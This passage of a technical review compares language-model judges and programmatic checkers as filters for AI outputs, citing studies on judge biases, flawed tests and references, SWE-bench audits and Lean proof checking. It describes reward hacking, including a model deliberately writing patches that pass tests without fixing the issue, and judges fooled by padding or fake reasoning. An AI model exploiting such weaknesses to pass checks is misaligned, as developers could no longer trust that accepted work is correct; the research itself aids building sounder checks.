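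Research has not settled which range is best for numerical scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges rated sentences slightly more accurately on scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on 1 to 7. Their judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. A developer who changes the scale should therefore set a new threshold from labelled examples.

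Rubrics split the decision into smaller ones, but a judge's overall impression can still affect every item. Essay graders call this the halo effect. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect in Sunkavalli's tests. Separate calls may strengthen another bias, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favoured their own work slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time.

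### Favouring related models

Self-preference matters wherever the same model writes candidates and judges them. A judge that scores its own work highly may simply be right, so measuring this bias requires some control for quality. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check and looked only at criteria the work had failed. Their measure is

*R* = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

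A value of 1 means no self-preference. In a test on code, each criterion was a unit test, and the judge had to say whether the program would pass it. *R* was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 still judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so its high *R* doesn't mean that it passed most of its own failures. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, its *R* was still between 7 and 15, so unusually hard-to-spot mistakes don't seem to fully explain the result. On a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", *R* was mostly between 1 and 1.5, and the effect was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges.

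Judges may also favour other models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families each assess answers from all four. They measured how much more the Qwen judge, for example, supported Qwen answers than the other judges did, because a preference for Qwen answers over other answers would mostly show that Qwen's were better. Each family's extra support for its own answers ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and averaged 6.7.

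Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is more predictable to them. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, but this is a correlation and doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. The effect also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in older Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B.

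### Length, style and order

Early studies often found that judges preferred longer answers. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used a single prompt for comparing answers, and other tests from the same year still found a length preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. After the summaries were rewritten to similar lengths, the figure was about 57%.

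Longer answers can also be better, so a more direct test of length bias adds words without adding content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this and found that Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and a Llama model favoured the padded answers, scoring 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly penalised the padding, at −0.12. All four usually preferred a complete answer to a shortened one, so they could recognise useful content. Length bias seems to depend on the judge and the prompt, so a developer should test for it on the candidates being judged.

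The appearance of careful reasoning can also sway a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which answers consisted of a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A model trained against the judge could exploit these errors.

The order in which candidates are presented matters when a gate compares them and keeps the better one. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Awuni and colleagues used older open-weight models and found that swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

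Random inconsistency alone can't explain a figure that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* regardless of order, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. The usual remedy is to run both orders and call it a tie if the winners differ. This cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any real preference the judge had in those cases. Forcing a choice may not have been worthwhile anyway, since Yagubyan's judges regularly picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10.

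### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of different models can reduce some of the faults of individual judges, but it can't correct mistakes that all its members share. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three judges' ratings of sentences, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35–37%. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

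Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they share. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if errors by one are unrelated to errors by the other and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. For *k* judges with an average correlation *φ*, the number of effective independent votes is

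*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, a second set of sentence pairs; AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a story; and RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two answers. Kohli also simulated how accurate each panel would have been if its members had made their errors independently.

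| Data | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's value, because a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. A panel can still protect against picking a bad one. But because the judges share errors, their unanimous verdicts are less reliable than they seem. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

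Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem of correlation between judges. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

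These tests used short classification and preference questions, many of which people also found ambiguous. The number of effective votes could differ for long agent trajectories or code. A developer can calculate it for any panel from a sample of labelled candidates.

### Agreement and accuracy

Judges can agree and still be wrong if they share errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and prompt agreed, and resolved the other cases by hand. An error shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as a correct verdict, so the study's average accuracy of 96.5% may be too high.

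Percent agreement can also overstate how well judges match people. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that the judges matched people in 79–85% of comparisons, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38–0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 at the one-in-three chance rate they assume. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

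Human preference is also a different standard from correctness. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.465. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.283, close to the bottom. Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly ahead of it on MT-Bench, at 0.489, but reached 0.875 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench result is more relevant for a gate that has to keep code that works or answers that are correct.

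## How programs and environments check a result, and where they err

A confident tone or familiar style doesn't affect a programmatic check. It errs when its rule covers too little or requires something the task doesn't. The table lists six common checks, roughly in order of how much a pass establishes.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The raw output | Other software can read it | Whether the content is any good |
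| Code runs | A program and an input | It finishes without an error on that input | Whether it did the task |
| Answer matches | A final answer and a stored reference | The rule treats the two as equal | Whether the reference is right and the reasoning sound |
| Tests pass | A program and a set of tests | It gives the expected results in the tested cases | All other cases |
| State reached | The final state and a list of conditions | The conditions hold | How the agent got there and what else it changed |
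| Proof accepted | A formal statement and a proof | The statement follows from the system's axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended |

### Valid format and running code

A format check tests whether other software can read the candidate. A training example may need a question and an answer in separate fields, and a written skill may need a name and a description. The check catches output that breaks off halfway, but a skill with useless instructions can pass.

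Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, can accept a theorem that contains a typo. If a model mistypes a variable's name, Lean's default settings may treat it as a new variable, and the file still compiles. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that such a mistake may only surface later, when the theorem turns out to be trivial or impossible to prove. They recommend turning off the setting that allows this.

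Running the code establishes a little more, but in the iron-ore task, the agent's program might still finish without an error and without finding any ore. The run also covers only one path through the program, so it won't reveal a bug in the code that replaces a broken pickaxe unless the pickaxe breaks. A failure doesn't prove that the code is wrong either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions that some tests in SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, could fail just because of the operating system or Python version.

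### Matching an answer to a reference

Answer checkers usually work in three steps. Suppose a response ends with "The probability is 1/2." and the stored reference is 0.5.

1. Extraction finds the final answer in the text. A crude rule that takes the last number would return 2, while a better one returns "1/2".
2. Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, a dollar sign or a final full stop.
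3. The equivalence test compares what is left. As strings, "1/2" and "0.5" differ, so a string comparison rejects the answer. A numeric comparison converts both to 0.5 and accepts it. Algebra software can also match expressions such as (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1.

Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Someone has to anticipate every form a correct answer can take, while a wrong answer rarely matches the reference by accident. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of equivalent answers, such as 0.5π and 90° for an angle, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

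One study tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples (a kappa of 0.93). All three checkers had a precision above 99%, but their average recall was 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Gupta and Joshi, who include this study in their review, report average recall of 86–93% in mathematics and 35–58% on general-science questions. Science answers probably contain more units and words, which are harder to cover with rules.

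Huang and colleagues found that the rules had lower recall on answers from stronger models and on more challenging datasets, falling to 0.78 on one dataset. They attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers are more complex and therefore harder for the rules to recognise. A developer who filters training data this way would lose a disproportionate share of the difficult examples.

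Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. If nearly all of a model's answers are correct, correct answers will make up a large share of even a good checker's few rejections.

### A full stop can change the verdict

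Studies like these depend on someone labelling the answers correctly. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this dependence by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. The audit used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and compared four configurations. LaTeX, in the table below, is a notation for typesetting mathematics.

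| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The last two rows are the same software with different settings, and their verdicts differed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Most of the errors had little to do with mathematics. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify with LaTeX. For example, it might accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Better normalisation could fix most of these cases.

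A real model produces some kinds of rewrite more often than others, so these percentages are not the error rates to expect in practice. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four rows cover somewhat different sets and are not exactly comparable.

The cascade accepted every rewrite it could parse, but returned no verdict on the 12.7% it couldn't. A gate that counts a missing verdict as a rejection discards those rewrites, although a second checker might have handled them. Xin therefore recommends reporting how often a checker returns a verdict, alongside its accuracy.

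The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numeric step accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* if

|*a* − *r*| / |*r*| ≤ 0.0001.

If the reference is 1,000 and the answer is 1,001, the relative difference is 0.001 and the checker rejects the answer. If they are 10,000 and 10,001, the difference is exactly 0.0001 and the checker accepts it. In the audit, the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. This pattern is not visible in the overall acceptance rate for such answers, which was 16.0%. A relative tolerance is reasonable for a physical measurement, but a count needs an exact comparison.

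### Faulty references

If the stored answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers and accepts answers that repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of tasks that require turning questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

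A reference can also be correct but incomplete, for example when a question has two valid answers and the dataset stores only one. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. They had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence test failed. Better matching rules help only with failures of the equivalence test, so someone still has to recheck the references to find the incomplete ones.

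### Passing the tests

Unit tests usually err in the opposite direction from answer matching, because they only cover the cases that their author thought of. Suppose a model has to write a function that says whether a year is a leap year, and returns this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test suite checks that the function returns "true" for 2024, "false" for 2023 and "true" for 2000. The function passes all three tests, but it is wrong because it returns "true" for 1900. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year.

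More tests help, but only if they reach the faulty cases. If a program is wrong on a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests expose it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so *p* is 0.0075. Testing three random years would expose the error about 2% of the time, and testing 100 would expose it about 53% of the time. A single test for 1900 would expose it every time. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a suite is.

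The problem has been well known since 2023, when Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. However, later work on a similar benchmark found that only about half of the programs that passed the old tests and failed the new ones were wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. When a small coding model attempted the tasks, 15.3% of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as the reward and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Only 47.6% of them were wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected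 correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, required a particular convention or hit a time limit.

The 47.6% estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs came from the same few tasks. The same procedure gave 45.4% and 62.8% for two other models. The result also depends on how thoroughly someone checks the tests for faults. Under the first version of Zhang's rules, the share of programs that were really wrong was 68.8%, and it fell as further review found more defects in the extra tests.

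These errors recur on every run, like the chest trick in the iron-ore task, and are concentrated in certain tasks. Zhang sampled 16 solutions for each of 250 tasks, and only 77 tasks had at least one solution that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. A developer can use a sample like this to find weak test suites before relying on them.

### Tests for software repairs

Checks on larger programming tasks often reuse tests that developers wrote for another purpose. In SWE-bench, each task comes from a real problem report, or issue, in an open-source project. The model has to fix the issue by changing the project's code, without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. Others, called regression tests, already pass on the old code and should still pass.

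These tests came with the original human fix, known as the reference patch, so they can depend on its details. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for such problems, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour that the description left out. The original fix for one such task resolved three issues, but the description given to the model covered only one.

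The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and tasks with unfair tests are naturally common in that group. Still, at least about 16% of all 500 tasks are flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or vague descriptions, and others have low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass. Low coverage was the most common issue human reviewers reported for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. The two audits complicate the general rule that tests err by accepting incorrect work, because tests written around one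 particular solution can reject a great deal of correct work.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined whether the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accept incorrect patches. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and the audit then ran each patch that passed alongside the reference patch. In 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, but that figure included three tasks in which the patch was the correct fix.

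The result depends heavily on which model is used. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8%, or 32.0% if the model wasn't given part of the reference patch. A different result isn't always wrong. If only differences on inputs that the issue mentions count, the shares for the two models are 8.2% and 21.8%.

These figures show how many tasks can let a wrong patch through when a model searches for one. For a developer who filters training data, it is more useful to know how many ordinary accepted patches are wrong. Rajan examined trajectories from a public training set for a coding agent, which had been selected because their patches passed the tests. Of the 873 patches that differed from the reference patch and gave a usable result, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the issue describes. A model judged about a third of these, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong, including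 one that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. Many of the other differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results.

In a second training set, 5.4% of the fixes were wrong. The tests' precision on such data was therefore around 93–95%, much better than the task-level figures might suggest. However, models made all of these judgements, and a second model that reviewed the first set judged more of its patches wrong, which would raise that set's share from 6.9% to as much as 10.5%.

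### Tests that a model writes

Tests that a model writes to fill gaps in coverage need checking too. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject wrong patches that the original suites had accepted. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Adding those tests would have made suites that were too lenient reject the correct fix. The bugs were often simple, such as importing a module from the wrong place. One test expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them.

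The sample covers only 11 tasks and one model, so the exact percentage may not carry over to other settings. But other research also suggests that good tests are hard to write. Rajan cites a benchmark in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

Running each new test on the reference patch removes those that reject it, but a remaining test is still useless if it also accepts the wrong patch. In the runs that included this step, a judge predicted which of the remaining tests would reject the wrong patch. Of the 42 positive predictions that Rajan could check by running the code, 16 were wrong because the test accepted both patches. A developer can instead run each test on both patches and keep it only if it passes on the reference and fails on the wrong one. With this stricter rule and newer models, Rajan obtained working tests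 for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

A newly generated skill usually has no reference patch, so the model has to write the tests from a description alone. If the model also wrote the skill, the same error can affect both. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year could write a leap-year function and a test that expects "true" for 1900. The test would accept the faulty function and reject a correct one.

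### Reading the state of the environment

An environment-based check examines what an agent changed. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write such checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Depending on the application, a check might query the browser, read a settings database or open a saved file. A check can distinguish two values in neighbouring spreadsheet cells from two values in one cell, even though the two cases may look almost the same in a screenshot.

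What the program reads affects what a pass means. If an agent edits a document and doesn't save it, a check that opens the file finds the old version. For some applications, the OpenComputer software tries to save the work before running the checks. An agent that forgot to save can then still pass if its edits are correct, but a pass no longer shows that the agent saved its work. This could matter for a skill that has to work without supervision.

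Each task has about seven checks, and its score is

*R* = (checks passed) / (all checks).

A filter that accepts high partial scores can let in a lot of incomplete work, because an attempt that passes six of seven checks has still left out part of the task. The strongest agent in the study, GPT-5.4, had an average score of 88.4% but passed every check on only 68.3% of tasks. Partial scores may still be useful for comparing agents or as a training signal.

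State checks can also contain software bugs. Wei and colleagues had an agent carry out 450 simple tasks, then compared the checks' verdicts with those of a language model that inspected the whole attempt. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks. In 76 of these, or 17% of all tasks, the check was faulty, for instance because it was based on a wrong assumption about how the application stores its data. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. The comparison can't find errors that the check and the language model share, so more checks may have been faulty.

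Repairing a programmatic check until it agrees with a language model could also introduce the model's mistakes. To test for this, Wei and colleagues compared the checks with human verdicts on a separate set of 120 tasks. Agreement rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after the repairs, so they mostly improved the checks.

This level of agreement applies to tasks that suit programmatic checks. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because each had at least one requirement that code couldn't reliably test. In a diagram, for example, a program can find the boxes, labels and arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect the right two boxes. Like a rubric, a state check can miss side effects that its author didn't anticipate, such as a deleted file.

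### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker offers the strongest guarantee in the table. In Lean, a model receives a formal statement and writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms. Unlike a test suite, a proof covers every case, even if there are infinitely many.

The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from the problem that someone wanted to solve. One cause is that Lean's arithmetic has conventions that ordinary mathematics doesn't. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a subtraction that would give a negative result gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Suppose someone translates two claims about integers but declares the variables as natural numbers:

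- (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is true for integers, but the translation is false. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3.
- *a* − *b* ≥ 0 is false for many integers, but the translation is always true and very easy to prove.

The first mistake makes a valid problem impossible to solve, and the second lets a proof of a trivial fact count as a proof of a false claim.

Translations can also omit part of a problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which its two sides are equal. The formal version contains only the inequality, so an accepted proof solves half of the problem. Other formal statements have contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One problem swaps two variables in its formula for an equation's solutions, and no translation can correct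 that.

Automatic checks for defects in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved there was a defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals don't give an error rate, because many of the warnings are false alarms and the same problem often appears in several versions of a benchmark.

The defects can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 statements with proven defects. Two proof-writing models had solved none of them before the correction, and afterward one solved three and the other two. Success rates fell when they tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark in which some statements had been too weak. A weak statement can also make a result seem more impressive than it is. The AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from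 a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was easier than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

Because of a bug in the software around the kernel, older versions of Lean could report success for a proof that the kernel had not fully checked. The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker that also limits which axioms a proof may use.

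No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches a problem in ordinary language, so a person or a language-model judge has to do it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs of informal and formal statements and asked about six types of error. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It is therefore useful for choosing which statements a person should review, but if used alone as a filter, it would reject many good translations.

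The same weakness limits systems that generate formal statements automatically. Gupta and Joshi cite a system in which a model translates its answer into Lean and then tries to prove it. The system's precision was 84.5%, lower than that of the simple answer-matching rules in mathematics, even though Lean's kernel checked every proof.

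## Judges and programs compared on the same outputs

To compare a judge with a program fairly, researchers need to run both on the same candidates and check their decisions against a third standard, usually human labels. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared the two without such a standard, on 1,917 records of agents using tools. The program and the judge each decided whether the tool results supported the agent's answer. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, because two gates that reject most answers will often agree by chance. The paper's interpretation is that the judge applies the program's requirements and others as well. The published rates don't fit this well, since they imply that the program rejected about six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted. Without a third standard, the comparison can't show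 whether the program, the judge or both were wrong.

Studies that do have a third standard cover web tasks, desktop tasks and mathematics, and they don't all favour the same kind of gate.

### Web tasks

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues ran four agents on tasks from five benchmarks and measured 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rules against expert labels. The judge with the highest precision was GPT-4o, which read the agent's reasoning, its actions and the accessibility tree of the final page.

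The last two columns below convert the rates into counts for 1,000 attempts, with an assumed 273 successes based on the proportion in the full dataset.

| Gate | Precision | Recall | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 153 | 30 |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 227 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 246 | 136 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 225 | 204 |

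Switching from the rules to the GPT-4o judge would let a developer keep about 74 more good trajectories and 68 more bad ones. On these figures, the two methods are about equally accurate overall, with the rules agreeing with the experts on about 85% of attempts and the judge on about 86%. The rules mostly err by rejecting good work, while the judge mostly errs by accepting bad work.

The rules often reject good work because they accept only one form of success, as in the WebArena task where an agent failed because it named Acadia National Park in a full sentence. A looser rule could search for the name anywhere in the reply, but it would also accept a reply that listed several parks. Some rules check a web page's code or the URL where the agent finished instead of comparing strings. These can also be too narrow, for example when a second listing on a shopping site meets the request equally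 well.

The judge's false positives often came from accepting the agent's claims. In one task, the agent had to filter a list by an identification number. It failed several times, then reported success, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent had the time on its screen but reported that the task was impossible, and the judge still passed it. A crude check for the right number in the reply would have caught this mistake.

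A test with a smaller judge, GPT-4o mini, suggests that the verdict depends heavily on the agent's own account. The judge's precision was 60.7% when it saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, and 64.5% when it also saw the final screenshot.

The GPT-4o judge and the official rules also both made more errors on some agents than on others. The table shows the agents' success rates on WebArena according to the experts, the judge and the rules.

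| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the judge both ranked Qwen higher, because the rules missed many of GPT-4o's successes and the judge accepted many of Qwen's failures. Filtering pooled trajectories from several agents with either method would therefore change the mix of agents as well as the quality. The judge shows no obvious bias toward the GPT-4o agent, since it overrated that agent less than it overrated Claude or Qwen.

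Precision also varied widely between benchmarks. The rules had a precision of 100% on WorkArena, which covers basic tasks in office software, and 25% on AssistantBench, which sends agents to live websites. The 25% figure is probably based on very few accepted attempts, because AssistantBench supplied only 33 of the 351 tasks. The GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena and 77.8% on AssistantBench.

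### If the experts were too lenient

Rosset and colleagues dispute some of the expert labels. They sampled 30 trajectories that the AgentRewardBench experts had called successful and had one expert review them under the guidelines used for the Universal Verifier. This reviewer judged 8 of the 30 failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a mattress listing whose picture was a phone screenshot.

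Rosset and colleagues call the result a false positive rate of 27%, but it is a share of the accepted attempts, which is usually called one minus the precision of the labels. With only 30 trajectories, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%. The labels aren't necessarily wrong in all eight cases, because the reviewer worked for the team whose guidelines set the stricter standard.

The dispute still matters for the comparison. Suppose that 27 of every 100 labelled successes were really failures and that every failure label was correct. The GPT-4o judge rejected only 17 of every 100 labelled successes, so it must have accepted at least 10 of those 27. Its precision would then be at most 62%, down from 70%.

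The labelling errors could raise or lower the rules' scores. The rules rejected 44 of every 100 labelled successes. If those 44 include all 27 mislabelled ones, the rules' precision would stay at 84% and their recall would rise from 56% to 76%, because many of their apparent mistakes would have been correct rejections. If the rules instead accepted all 27, their precision would fall to 44% and their recall to 40%. The first case is more plausible for errors like the mattress, where a rule that checks for one particular page would reject the wrong one, but the true figures are probably between the two.

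### Desktop tasks

Programmatic checks did much better than a language-model judge in OpenComputer. Wei and colleagues had people assess 120 completed attempts at desktop tasks, then scored the same attempts with both methods, using the same checklist for each task. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each checklist item, then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

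| Gate | Tasks with the same verdict as people | Checklist items with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic checks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| Judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task has about seven items, and a mistake on one can change the overall verdict. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two gates never erred on the same task, the judge would have been wrong alone 25 times and the programs 7 times, a split that would be very rare between equally accurate gates. The figures measure only agreement, not how often each gate was too lenient or too strict.

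Wei and colleagues attribute most of the gap to information that the screen shows unclearly or not at all. One example is the earlier spreadsheet mistake, in which two values were typed into one cell instead of two. Other mistakes were in partly hidden panels or involved formatting applied to the wrong selection.

Terminal work is harder still for a judge to assess, because a screenshot shows only the lines in view and an error message may have scrolled away. In one example, a command failed and never produced its output file. A program can check for the file directly, while the judge has to infer from a few visible lines whether it exists.

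### How Wei and colleagues built the checks

An AI agent wrote and extensively tested the programs in this comparison. For each application, it listed every part of the application's state that code could inspect and chose a way to read each one. It then wrote about 18 commands that return the state or test a condition. It ran them in the real application on cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and fixed the ones that gave the wrong result.

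The next stage was the comparison with a language model described earlier. A strong agent attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system saved the final state of each attempt. If the program was at fault, the system could change the program's code or documentation, but not the attempt, the task or the expected result. It then ran the new version on the same saved state, for up to three rounds.

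For example, one task required the agent to import three images into the photo program darktable, rate them and attach a tag to all three. The language model judged that the agent had met all ten criteria, but the checking program failed it on the four that concerned the tag. The checking program looked for tag names in the database file "library.db", but darktable now keeps them in "data.db". The query returned an error, which the checking program counted as a failure by the agent. After the checking program was repaired, all ten checks passed.

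These repairs account for about 9 of the 15 points by which the programs led the judge. The judge's agreement with people was 79%, compared with 85.2% for the original programs and 94.1% for the repaired ones. A language model was less accurate than the programs as a filter, but it was useful for finding their bugs.

The comparison favours programs because Wei and colleagues had already removed the tasks that code couldn't test reliably, and because the checklist came from the system that wrote the programs. If the checklist left out something the user had asked for, the people, the judge and the programs could all agree on every item and miss the omission.

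### Mathematics

In mathematics, most checking programs compare an answer with a stored reference, and a language model can do the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that measured both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

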